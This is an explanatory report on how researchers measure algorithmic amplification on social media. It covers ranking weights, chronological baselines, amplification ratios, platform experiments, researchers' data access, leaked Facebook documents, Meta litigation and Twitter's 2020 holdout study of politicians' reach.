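# Platform-Run Experiments and Independent Audits as Evidence on Social Media Amplification

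## What algorithmic amplification is and how it is measured

Social media platforms hold far more posts than anyone can read, so each platform uses a ranking algorithm to choose and order the posts each user sees. Algorithmic amplification is the extra reach that this algorithm gives to some content, relative to a stated baseline. The baseline is the feed or pool of posts with which a researcher compares the ranked feed. The term comes up mostly in arguments about whether feeds give false claims and extremist material more reach than they would otherwise have, and whether feeds favour one political side.

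Evidence on these questions comes mostly from platform-run experiments and independent audits. In a platform-run experiment, a company gives different users different feeds and logs what happens. People outside the company mostly cannot do this, so they run audits that don't need its cooperation. They open artificial accounts and note what the algorithm recommends, or ask volunteers to install a browser extension that records their screens. Occasionally, a company and outside academics run an experiment together. How far to trust any of these studies depends first on what it measures.

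### How an engagement-based feed works

A platform's managers want people to come back and look at advertisements, but that goal is little help in choosing the next post to show someone. Clicks, likes and replies are more useful because they come within moments of a post being shown. Predicting engagement is therefore at the core of almost every large platform's system, according to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Narayanan, 2023). Engagement-based ranking orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will click, like, reply, share or linger.

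X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest example to follow because the company published much of its code in March 2023 and again in 2026. The software first gathers candidate posts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reconstructs the 2023 version, in which each request for a feed pulled in roughly 1,500 posts, about half of them from accounts the user followed. The newer version, according to the description X (2026) publishes with its code, searches accounts the user doesn't follow for posts that match their past engagement. It also drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

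A neural network then estimates, for each remaining post, how likely this user is to take each of 15 actions, which range from liking, replying and lingering to muting the author or reporting the post. The estimate rests on past behaviour. Narayanan boils the logic down to asking how similar users engaged with similar posts. A formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

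score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + … + w(report) × P(report)

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. Finally, the software lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author, so that no one account fills the screen, and sorts the remaining posts by score.

Changing one weight can reorder a feed. In the 2023 code, a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Suppose the network predicts a 2% chance of a reply, 1% of a repost and 10% of a like for an argument about tax, and 0.5%, 5% and 30% for a photograph of a dog. The argument scores 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.33 and ranks above the photograph, which scores about 0.27. Li and Gao report that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the value of a reply to 5.0. If the other two weights and the predictions stay the same, the argument's score falls to 0.16 and the photograph's to about 0.23, so the photograph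 ranks first.

Companies set such weights partly by managers' judgement and partly by A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions of a product on live users. Dean Eckles, an MIT researcher who once worked at Facebook, described the practice in written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking* (2021). He added that established platforms do not usually optimise for short-run engagement alone. Some also predict survey answers, such as whether a user would call a post important.

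### Amplified compared with what

Every ordering of posts puts some ahead of others, so the claim that "the algorithm amplifies anger" has no definite meaning unless it specifies which ordering is the comparison. Even sorting by date is an algorithm, as Eckles points out. *The Myth of "The Algorithm"* (Lum and Lazovich, 2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines amplification as the reach content gains beyond what it would have had under "some other neutral baseline algorithm". Much of the essay questions whether a neutral baseline exists.

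Most researchers measure amplification against a reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, with no personalised ranking. Some lawmakers have used a similar baseline. A 2021 US bill, the Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, would have made companies liable when their algorithms amplified misinformation that led to violence, but it exempted feeds in date order.

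This baseline is useful because it holds constant whom a person follows. Someone who follows angry people will see anger in either feed, so only the extra anger in the ranked feed comes from the ranking. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) notes that even this difference is ambiguous, because people may want the angrier posts from the accounts they follow but have no setting to request them. The researchers therefore asked 806 Twitter users about individual posts in both feeds, and built another comparison feed from the posts those users said they valued.

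Whether a ranking algorithm amplifies a type of content can depend on the baseline used for comparison. For example, angry posts might make up 12% of a ranked feed, 8% of the chronological feed and 15% of what the user would pick on reflection. The ranking would then increase the share of angry posts by 50% relative to the chronological feed, but reduce it by 20% relative to what the user would pick.

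Eckles observes that TikTok and YouTube have no obvious default ordering to serve as a baseline for measuring amplification, so a law that set one baseline for every service could produce absurd results there. The problem also arises on services that do have a chronological alternative, because a ranked feed usually includes posts from strangers, and a feed of followed accounts provides no natural baseline for those posts.

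### Two ratios

One standard measure starts from the author of a post. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, could use it because they worked with Twitter's own logs and with a group of users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed. They define reach as the number of users who encountered at least one post from a given set. A user "encounters" a post when at least half of it stays on the screen for half a second. The measure is then:

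amplification = (reach in ranked group ÷ size of ranked group) ÷ (reach in chronological group ÷ size of chronological group) − 1

In a hypothetical experiment, 4 million users have the ranked feed and 1 million have the chronological one. A senator's posts reach 600,000 users in the ranked group and 100,000 in the chronological group, or 15% and 10%. Amplification is therefore 0.15 ÷ 0.10 − 1 = +50%. It would be zero if the posts reached the same share of both groups.

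Reach counts people rather than views, so a party's figure is not the average of its members' figures. For example, if two politicians from the same party each reach 100 people under both the chronological and the ranked feed, in equally large groups of users, each scores 0%. But if the chronological feed shows both politicians to the same 100 people and the ranked feed shows them to different people, the party reaches 100 people under the first feed and 200 under the second, so it scores +100%. Anyone who claims that an algorithm favours a party needs to specify which calculation the claim is based on.

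Outsiders have no such logs, but a volunteer's browser can record what appeared on one person's screen, and researchers can separately count what that person's friends published. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, turned the measure round to fit this kind of data. For a group G of the accounts a user follows:

a(G) = N_shown(G) ÷ (N_published(G) × share of all friends' posts shown) − 1

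If friends publish 1,000 posts and 100 of them appear on the screen, the share shown is 0.1. If group G publishes 200 of the posts and 30 of those appear, a(G) = 30 ÷ (200 × 0.1) − 1 = +50%. The other friends publish 800 posts, of which 70 appear, so the same formula gives 70 ÷ (800 × 0.1) − 1 = −12.5%.

Two studies can therefore both report "+50%" while measuring different things. Reader-side scores, weighted by how much each group publishes, always sum to zero, so some groups can gain only if others lose. Every party can score above zero at once on the author-side measure, for instance if people with the ranked feed scroll further or see politicians they do not follow. The baselines also differ. The author-side ratio uses what people with a chronological feed actually saw, which depends on when they opened the app. The reader-side ratio uses everything friends published, including posts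 made while the user was asleep. Bouchaud and colleagues pooled two weeks of posts so that the boost the algorithm gives to recent material would count as part of its effect.

### Why zero does not mean fair

The most common complaint about chronological baselines is that they favor frequent posters. An account that posts twenty times a day takes up twenty times as much of the feed as one that posts once, and *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) adds that new posts push out older ones regardless of quality or relevance. Ranking weakens the link between posting often and being seen. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) fitted a model to five years of Italian Twitter data and found that visibility rose with posting, but less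 than proportionally. Bouchaud and colleagues measured amplification of +162% for the quietest tenth of accounts, with a wide margin of error, and −22% for accounts that posted more than ten times a day.

Those figures could mean that the algorithm favours people who post rarely or that the baseline favours people who post often, and there is no way to tell which from the figures alone. This matters for political comparisons because, if one party's members post in bursts, a rule that ranks repeated authors lower will reduce that party's amplification whatever its politics.

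A deeper problem is that a chronological feed preserves the effects of past recommendations, because earlier rankings, search results and "who to follow" suggestions all helped decide whom people follow today. Lum and Lazovich showed how much this can hide by simulating 100 accounts whose interests all came from the same distribution. Their ranking gave some accounts an undeserved boost, and each user had a 5% chance of following any account that appeared in their feed. After 50 rounds, they measured amplification against a chronological feed. When the boost had stayed constant, they found no amplification, however large the boost was, because the favoured accounts had gained enough extra followers to fill the chronological feed too. When earlier rankings had been unbiased and the current boost was large, the same calculation gave those accounts about four times the impressions they would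 get in a chronological feed. If earlier rankings had been biased and the platform had since reduced the boost, the ranking would have appeared to disadvantage the accounts it favoured.

Real people do not follow accounts at random, so the size of the distortion on an actual platform is unknown. Because of the distortion's direction, a measured figure near zero is weak evidence of even treatment for accounts that a platform has long favoured. The ratios still accurately describe how two feeds differ on a given day, and a large figure still needs an explanation. Lum and Lazovich prefer to drop the baseline for some purposes. They suggest counting how many people see plainly harmful posts and, for disputes about fairness, measuring how unequally exposure is distributed across groups, alongside how satisfied readers are.

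### What feeds show, what they do to people, what they do to societies

Both ratios measure exposure, meaning what the algorithm shows people. They don't measure whether those posts change the reader, for example by making a voter angrier or better informed, or how years of such feeds affect a country, its parties and its press. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that much of the field's confusion comes from conflating these levels. Experiments fairly consistently find that feed design changes exposure, but they find small or contradictory effects on attitudes. Neither result settles how feeds affect a society.

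To find out how a feed affects individuals, a company can randomly assign users to a ranked or chronological feed and later compare the two groups. Randomisation makes the groups similar on average in age, politics and temperament, as well as in traits nobody thought to measure. If users chose their own feeds, a later difference might only reflect existing differences between people who prefer each one.

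People in an experiment do not always stay in the group they were randomly assigned to. Twitter users assigned to the ranked feed, for example, could turn it off. Suppose the ranked feed raises the number of political posts a person sees each week from 10 to 15, and a fifth of the assigned group switches it off. That group then averages 14 posts. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people complied, so here it is 4 posts rather than 5. Excluding the people who switched would recover the 5-post effect only if they were otherwise like everyone else, but people who seek out the setting probably differ from those who don't.

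Interference, which occurs when one user's treatment affects another user's outcome, is harder to correct and biases a simple comparison of groups. A person with a chronological feed still sees what friends repost, and those friends may have found it through ranking. Huszár and colleagues acknowledge this and expect it to make the groups look more alike, so their figures probably understate the real effect. Eckles is less confident because politicians adapt their posts to the ranked feed that nearly all their readers have, and would write differently if everyone switched to a chronological feed. He would not be surprised if key results vanished or reversed. It is reasonable to expect reposts between groups to make the measured effect smaller, but that reasoning does not cover changes in what people write, which an experiment cannot observe if it leaves most users on the ranked feed.

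Bak-Coleman and colleagues use a power grid to illustrate the problem with inferring effects on societies from effects on individuals. If engineers raise demand at a few randomly chosen substations, the rest of the grid compensates and nothing fails. If they raise it at enough substations, the whole grid loses power, including the substations they left alone. In both cases the substations with raised demand fare the same as the others, so a naive reader would conclude that demand does not cause blackouts. Removing a cause also does not always undo its effect. Long-time users of a language app who stop for a week will still speak the language, but this does not show that the app taught them nothing.

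Simulation is one way around the problem. Pisani and colleagues used their Italian model to simulate switching everyone to a chronological feed at once. Attention spread over more politicians and news outlets, their audiences became less segregated, and engagement fell modestly. The model tracks real engagement well (a correlation of 0.86 across months) and segregation less well (0.61). It also assumes that politicians and news outlets would not change what they post, so it leaves out the adaptation that worries Eckles.

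### Five points of control

Studies of amplification differ in method, but much of their value depends on how far the people who run them control five things.

1. The question. A company tests what it wants to know, which is often how a change affects its own metrics. Outsiders can ask what they like, within the limits of the data they can get.
2. Who gets which feed. Without control over assignment there is no randomisation, and differences between users are easy to mistake for effects of the algorithm.
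3. The record of what was seen. Twitter could log each half-second on any device. The browser extension that Bouchaud and colleagues used worked on desktop computers and missed phones entirely.
4. Knowledge of changes to the algorithm. Huszár and colleagues report that the ranking changed during their experiment, partly because Twitter used the experiment's own results to improve it. An outsider who measured X before and after August 2026 without knowing about the new reply weight could easily have credited the difference to the news.
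5. The decision to publish. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, rate platform-run experiments as the strongest way to identify causes, but rare and subject to the platform's discretion. In 2023 Narayanan knew of only two published studies in which major platform companies had examined the effects of their own algorithms.

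## Why companies can see and test their algorithms and outsiders cannot

A platform company needs to know what its feed does in order to sell advertising and improve the product, so it already holds most of what a study of amplification would require. Thorburn, Stray and Bengani (2024) write in *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency* that large platforms run hundreds of experiments every week and rarely publish the results. Most of these experiments probably concern small matters, such as the look of a button, but some test the ranking itself.

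### What a platform holds

Each time someone opens the app, the company's servers choose posts to send, and the app reports which ones stayed on the screen and for how long. The company stores these reports in an exposure log, which records who saw each post, when, and where in the feed. It can also store the candidate posts that the algorithm did not show, along with their scores. An engineer can then test a new scoring formula without changing anyone's feed. At X, for example, an engineer could take last Tuesday's candidate posts, lower the weight on replies from 13.5 to 5.0, and count how many posts would have dropped out of each user's top fifty. An outsider who records a volunteer's screen has only the posts that made it into the feed.

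Replaying old data in this way cannot show how people would have reacted to the other feed. To learn that, the company has to assign feeds at random, which it can do for millions of people at once. Samples this large matter because many effects are small. Suppose 10% of users reply to a political post on a given day, and a change to the ranking raises this to 10.1%. On a platform with a billion daily users, that means a million more people replying each day. By the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level), a researcher would need about 1.4 million people in each group to detect it. A study of 1,000 volunteers, split in half, could reliably detect only a rise to about 16% or more.

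Past tests are valuable too, because a company's staff may already know the answer to a question that legislators are still debating. Researchers asked for A/B test data during the debate over the EU's data-access rules, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns's (2026) account of a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller. But as Thorburn and colleagues point out, people who don't know which experiments a company has run can hardly know what to ask for.

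The company also knows when it changed the algorithm. In 2017 Facebook began counting an "angry" reaction as five likes, then cut that weight in stages until it reached zero in September 2020. Outsiders learned of this only in 2021, from leaked documents.

### How research access opened and closed

Twitter and Facebook both opened application programming interfaces (APIs) in 2006. An API lets a program request data directly from a company's servers instead of copying it from web pages. The companies built these interfaces for software developers, but academics soon used them to collect posts, follower lists and counts of likes and shares. Twitter's was easier to use, which helps explain why so much social media research is about Twitter.

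From 2010, Facebook's interface let an app collect details about the person who installed it and about that person's friends. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used this to gather data through a personality quiz and passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. About 300,000 people installed the app, and Facebook later estimated that it had exposed the data of up to 87 million. Facebook had stopped apps from collecting friends' data in this way by 2015, but the story became a scandal only in March 2018. Within weeks the company restricted what programs could collect from its pages, groups and events and from Instagram. Researchers who had nothing to do with Kogan also lost access to data.

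Facebook offered selected academics a substitute through Social Science One, a new body that chose which projects received data. *Here are the social media and democracy research projects* (Schmidt, 2019) announced the first of them in April 2019. The main dataset described links that people had shared on Facebook, with random noise added to protect individuals. In 2021 an Italian researcher, Fabio Giglietto, noticed that its figures did not match a report Facebook had published. Facebook then admitted that it had left out the roughly half of its US users whose political leaning it could not detect. It blamed a technical error and apologised. Researchers had by then been using the data for more than a year, with no independent record to check it against.

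Twitter, by contrast, gave approved academics free access to its full archive in January 2021 and let them collect up to 10 million posts a month. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and it withdrew the free academic service in 2023 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The cheapest paid plan introduced that spring cost $100 a month and covered 10,000 posts, a thousandth of the old allowance.

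In August 2024, Facebook's parent company, Meta, closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to see which public posts were attracting the most engagement. Facebook had bought it in 2016. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, used it to publish a daily list of the Facebook links with the most engagement, and right-wing commentators often dominated the list. Facebook's managers objected that engagement is not the same as reach, and that a list of the most widely seen posts would look quite different. The objection was fair, but only Facebook had the data to test it.

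The replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes view counts, which partly addresses that objection. Approved researchers can search public posts on Facebook and Instagram, with tight limits on what they can export. View counts don't show who saw a post, whether they followed its author, or what they would have seen in a chronological feed. Meta's *Other research tools and data catalogue* (2025) also lists a pilot that shares some Instagram data with researchers who study the well-being of teenagers and young adults. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit, runs the pilot with Meta, and Meta neither picks the researchers nor comments on their questions. This gives researchers more independence, though Meta still determines which data are available to them.

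Despite these programmes, a British taskforce on data access concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers. Gardener (2026), summarising the findings in *Final report*, blames platforms for restricting or withdrawing tools that researchers had used. EU law now lets researchers request non-public data, but according to Bruns, regulators had approved no requests by mid-September 2026.

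Even with Twitter's generous interface of 2021, researchers could not get exposure logs or assign feeds at random. The interface did supply one thing an outside audit needs, the list of everything a volunteer's friends had posted. Bouchaud and colleagues used that list as the denominator in their reader-side ratio. Without free access, an auditor has to pay for the list or scrape it, which means using software to copy pages from the website.

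### Pressure on researchers who collect their own data

Researchers can technically scrape a platform or use browser extensions without the company's permission, but this usually breaks its terms of service. New York University's Ad Observatory ran into this problem with a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements volunteers saw on Facebook and the reasons Facebook gave for showing them. In October 2020, Facebook demanded that the project stop. In August 2021, it suspended the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to CrowdTangle and Facebook's archive of advertisements.

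Facebook argued that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to take part. It also cited a privacy order that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer regulator, had imposed after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reviewed the extension's code and found that it collected advertisements rather than friends' posts or profiles. An FTC official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, that the order allowed for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook then conceded that the order itself had not required the suspensions, but still defended them. Neither side went to court, so no judge ruled on whether terms of service can forbid such a tool.

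About 1,500 volunteers ran an extension for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, that recorded their Instagram feeds. In 2020 the group reported that Instagram seemed to favour pictures of people showing bare skin. Facebook told the group in May 2021 that the project broke its terms, and raised concerns under European privacy law because the feeds contained other people's posts. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat of legal action, but Facebook denied making one. The group closed the project in July and deleted its data, saying it could not risk a lawsuit against a company of that size. No court considered the merits in this case either.

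In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had scraped posts for reports on hate speech and false claims. X wanted damages for the advertisers it said the reports had driven away. The Knight First Amendment Institute and three civil-liberties groups filed a brief arguing that companies should not use breach-of-contract claims to punish criticism. Judge Charles Breyer agreed with much of this argument and dismissed the case on 25 March 2024 (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)*, 2024). Kolodny, in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*, quotes his view that the "case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech."

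X appealed. At a hearing in autumn 2026, appeal judges questioned its claim for contract damages and the idea that nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. There appears to be no ruling yet. Even a complete win for CCDH would not make scraping lawful in general, because X sued over lost advertising, not damage to its servers, and another company could frame its case differently.

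Legal disputes can also cost researchers a great deal of money, even when they win. X has brought cases in several countries against Media Matters, a watchdog that reported in 2023 that X was showing big brands' ads beside pro-Nazi posts. In December 2025 an appeals court let the suits in Ireland and Singapore continue. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reports that Media Matters says it has spent millions of dollars on the dispute. X's terms of service from November 2024 also set a charge of $15,000 for every million posts that someone views by automated means in a day. A university's lawyers may well stop a project over such a charge long before a court rules on whether it is enforceable.

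Outsiders face technical obstacles as well as legal ones. In September 2021 Facebook changed the code of its web pages in a way that disrupted both the Ad Observatory's extension and Citizen Browser, a paid panel that the news organisation The Markup ran to record people's feeds. Facebook denied that it made the change to block them. Outsiders' tools depend on page layouts that a company can alter at any time and for any reason, and researchers often cannot tell whether a tool has broken or the feed has changed.

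### What leaked documents revealed about ranking

Much of what outsiders know about internal tests comes from Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager who copied thousands of pages of documents before leaving the company in 2021. *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on them that September. The most important stories for the study of amplification concern a change Facebook announced in January 2018, called "meaningful social interactions".

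Facebook gave the public a hopeful account of this change. *These Researchers Are Trying to Keep Facebook Users From Feeling Depressed* (Abril, 2019) describes company researchers who found that people felt worse after endless scrolling and better when they commented on and liked one another's posts. Facebook therefore began to show more posts from friends and family and fewer from businesses. According to the leaked documents, the company was also worried about its business because people had been commenting and posting less. The new formula gave one point for a like, five for a reaction or a simple reshare, and up to 30 for a substantial comment, then adjusted the total for how closely the two people were connected.

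Facebook's own data scientists soon warned that the formula rewarded outrage. They found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and political parties in Europe told the company that they had shifted towards attacking opponents because attacks now reached more people. The parties' complaint is evidence for the adaptation that worries Eckles.

Staff also tested remedies. One part of the formula boosted posts that were predicted to be reshared in long chains. Removing that boost for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in the spring of 2020. When staff proposed extending it to other subjects, Zuckerberg was reluctant to do so if it would noticeably reduce meaningful social interactions, according to an internal summary of the meeting. In another test, staff set the weight of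 the "angry" reaction to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before.

Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, because partisan hostility in the United States had been growing for decades before the company existed. That is true, but the reply addresses a claim about whole societies, while the tests measured what appeared in feeds.

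Some of the leaked results supported Facebook's argument that ranking makes feeds more useful. In early 2018 a researcher at the company turned off ranking for about 0.05% of users. These users hid about 50% more posts than others did, which suggests that they disliked what they saw, and their meaningful social interactions fell by about 20%. They also scrolled for longer and saw more advertisements, so Facebook earned more from them, at least in the short run. This counts against the claim that Facebook ranks posts only to sell more advertising. Nick Clegg, Facebook's head of global affairs, told television interviewers in October 2021 that removing the algorithm would expose people to more hate speech and misinformation. Outsiders could not check his claim because the company had not published its tests.

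The documents also included 19 internal studies on health, according to a case study by Harvard's Shorenstein Center. One experiment, Project Daisy, hid the number of likes on Instagram posts to try to relieve pressure on teenagers. Staff found no change in overall measures of well-being, but managers expected the press and parents to welcome the feature. Instagram introduced it as an option in May 2021.

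### The deactivation study and the 2026 trials

Lawsuits have since revealed more of the companies' internal research. In November 2025, lawyers for US school districts suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat filed a brief in federal court, the *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). It discusses Project Mercury, a study that Meta ran in 2020 with Nielsen, a survey firm, to learn what happens when people stop using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

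The school districts allege that Meta called off further work, blamed the result on hostile media coverage, and later told Congress that it could not quantify harm to teenage girls. One Meta researcher had objected that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another compared silence about the findings to tobacco companies withholding their research on cigarettes.

In a statement quoted by Legal Reader, Meta spokesman Andy Stone responded that the study was a pilot meant to overcome "expectation effects". People who believe Facebook is bad for them may feel better after quitting because they expect to. Stone said the pilot did not solve this problem, so Meta did not continue. Fast Company reports that he also said the result made intuitive sense but showed nothing about the actual effect of using the platform.

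Stone's objection is serious. People know when they have quit Facebook, so a deactivation study can't have a placebo, and participants rate their own moods. But published studies of this kind have the same problem, and academics still treat them as imperfect evidence. Haidt and Rausch (2026) go further and count a randomised trial by Meta among the evidence that using social media less improves mental health. It would help to check whether people who had no bad opinion of Facebook also felt better after stopping. Meta could settle much of the argument by releasing the data, but when the filing appeared, the company was asking the court to strike the underlying documents. Stone said Meta objected to the breadth of the request, not to all unsealing. Even with the data, the study couldn't separate the effect of ranking from that of everything else on the site, because it tested leaving Facebook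 altogether.

After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* reports that a New Mexico jury found Meta liable on 24 March 2026 for misleading consumers about safety, and that a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable the next day for harm to a young woman. Fortune (2026) reports that she was awarded $6 million. Brian Boland, a former Meta executive, called the company a "black box" at the Los Angeles trial, but by then jurors were regularly reading Meta's internal documents (Dinzeo, 2026, *In US social media trial, Meta's internal records complicate its youth narrative*).

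Later cases concerned how Meta handled research. In a federal trial in Oakland that August, a lawyer for Colorado accused Meta of "scrubbing" information from internal documents to hide it from the public, according to MLex (2026). Documents that became public in the autumn show that Meta had an internal goal of getting academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who blames social media for poor mental health among the young. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* adds that the company had meanwhile turned down staff who wanted to study teenagers' health. In August, Meta agreed to a settlement worth billions of dollars over harm to young users. The settlement still needed a court's approval in September, according to Boutopoulou.

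The trials have produced more evidence about teenagers than about amplification. In After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*, Haidt and Rausch announce a collection of 31 internal Meta studies made public by leaks and lawsuits. That is probably fewer than the company runs in a week, and the people who chose what to copy or quote in court had their own purposes. Stone has an interest in complaining of "cherry-picked quotes", but plaintiffs' lawyers are paid to find the worst documents, so their selection can't be treated as a fair sample.

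### Why a company keeps its results to itself

Facebook learned in June 2014 that publishing its experiments could hurt the company. That month Adam Kramer, a data scientist at Facebook, and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published an experiment on 689,003 users in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, testing whether emotions spread through a feed. For one week in January 2012, the software randomly withheld some posts containing positive words from one group and some posts containing negative words from another. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative words. Users who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more positive words and fewer negative ones.

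The effect was tiny, but people were furious that Facebook had tried to alter users' moods without asking them. The company had treated acceptance of its general terms as consent, and the journal published an expression of concern about this. Facebook apologised for how it had communicated the research and promised stricter internal review. The critics had good reason to object, yet the company had been adjusting feeds for years, often with larger effects, and few people had complained. A manager could reasonably conclude that it was safer to run experiments without publishing them.

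A senior data analyst at Meta still held that view in 2026, when he told a Tennessee jury that the company should keep its user research internal. He said a famous leak had shown him that outsiders could cause it to be "misinterpreted and misrepresented", according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. Lawsuits strengthen the incentive to avoid studying harm, because a study that finds it helps a plaintiff show that the company knew. The Los Angeles jury found that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", and a company that never runs such a study has no record of it to hand over. Thorburn and colleagues worry that laws forcing companies to disclose their tests could also discourage them from testing for social harm at all.

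Companies also have better reasons for secrecy than avoiding embarrassment, and the strongest is privacy. An exposure log can reveal someone's illness, religion or sexuality, and removing the name may not be enough if the pattern of posts is distinctive. Cambridge Analytica got its Facebook data through an academic, and Facebook later paid a $5 billion penalty to settle the FTC's privacy case. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), about its joint research on the 2020 US election, names public concern about privacy and legal duties to protect it as a major obstacle to earlier research.

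Meta's record makes it an awkward advocate for privacy. A New Mexico jury found that it had wilfully lied 26 times about matters including data privacy and the investigation of outside apps after Cambridge Analytica, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. Platforms also told EU officials that researchers could not be trusted with sensitive data, but Bruns notes that they regularly sell such data to customers. Still, the argument for privacy doesn't depend on the record of the company making it.

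The privacy argument covers less than companies often suggest. It is a good reason not to hand over raw logs, but a poor one for withholding the finding that a group of two million users saw 8% more political posts after a ranking change, since that figure identifies nobody. Researchers can also send their calculations to the company's servers and receive only the totals, an approach Thorburn and colleagues recommend.

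Security and trade secrets are better reasons for withholding details of the algorithm. A spammer who knows the weight on replies can organise fake replies, and a rival who reads a company's recent tests can learn which features to copy without repeating the failed tests. X has published many of its weights, so at least one company considers the risk from spammers acceptable. The risk from rivals fades with time. A competitor today can't gain much from the results of a 2018 test on a formula that Facebook has since replaced.

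Cost is harder for an outsider to judge. The company has to build and maintain a research interface, vet applicants and answer their questions, and none of this earns it anything. An experiment can also lose money if people like the new feed less. These costs are small compared with the revenue of Meta or Google but could be a burden for a smaller platform.

### How sound studies can mislead

Suppose a company runs eight large, careful experiments on different parts of its ranking algorithm. Each measures how much one feature changes the share of hostile posts in the feed, and the results, in percentage points, are +6, +5, +4, +3, +1, 0, −1 and −2. On average, a feature adds 2 points. The company publishes only the last three results, which average −1, so a reader would conclude that ranking features tend to make the feed slightly less hostile.

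Every published figure in this example is correct. A reviewer could check the randomisation and rerun the analysis on the original data without finding a fault, because the error comes from the absence of five studies that the reviewer never sees. Larger samples would not fix this and would only make the reader more certain of the wrong answer.

A leak produces the opposite error if the leaker copies only the two most alarming results, which average +5.5. Reading the leaked and published studies together is better than reading either set alone, but the reader still doesn't know how many tests are missing or the direction of their results. A list of all eight experiments, made before anyone knew the results, would at least show that three were still unpublished.

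A company can bias its body of research without hiding a finished study. It might run small pilots, stop those with unwelcome results on the ground that the method needs work, and expand the rest. Each decision could be defensible, as Meta says its decision on Project Mercury was. But if managers look harder for flaws when they dislike a result, the studies they continue will favor the company, even if nobody intends to deceive.

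## Twitter's permanent control group

When Twitter began ranking its home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the old chronological feed, and those accounts still had it four years later. Companies use control groups like this, called holdouts, to measure a feature's effects. Twitter's engineers wanted the holdout to help them improve the ranking. In October 2021, the company published a study that used it to compare how much extra reach the algorithm gave left-wing and right-wing politicians.

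The study by Huszár and colleagues is probably still the best-known experiment a platform has published on its own algorithm. Its figures describe Twitter's feed in the spring and summer of 2020. Twitter has since changed its owner, name and ranking system, so the figures are not evidence of what X shows people now.

### Two groups of users

In June 2020 the experiment covered 58,087,969 accounts, or 5% of all accounts on Twitter. About 11.6 million had the chronological feed. The other 46.5 million, a 4% sample, had the same ranked feed as everyone else and served as the comparison. Twitter randomly assigned existing accounts when the experiment began and new accounts when they were created. Many of the 58 million accounts were dormant, and roughly 7 million logged in on a given day.

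The ranked feed differed in more than its order. It also contained tweets from strangers, often because someone the user followed had liked them.

The contrast between the groups was imperfect. People with the ranked feed could switch to "latest tweets first" on their phones, although the app switched them back after a period of inactivity. Huszár and colleagues still counted these people in the ranked group, so the results are intention-to-treat effects. Twitter also continued to personalise the chronological group's search results, trends, notifications and suggestions of whom to follow. The suggestions matter most because, as Lum and Lazovich's simulation showed, an algorithm that steers people towards certain accounts also changes their chronological feed. The experiment therefore measures the effect of ranking the home timeline, where users spent most of their time, but not the effects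 of anything else Twitter's algorithms did.

### What the researchers counted

The researchers counted a tweet as seen once half of it had stayed on the screen for half a second. A user can notice a name in that time but can hardly read a tweet. The researchers could not try a stricter threshold because Twitter had built this one into its app.

The researchers gathered 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany. To be included, a country needed at least 100,000 users in the chronological group and a reliable list of its legislators' accounts. Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands had too few users, while India, Brazil and Turkey lacked reliable lists. All seven countries are wealthy democracies, and the ranking may have treated politicians differently elsewhere.

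The team counted legislators' tweets, replies and quote tweets from 1 April to 15 August 2020. They left out plain retweets, since several legislators might retweet the same post. They calculated the author-side amplification ratio for each day, using only views from the legislator's own country.

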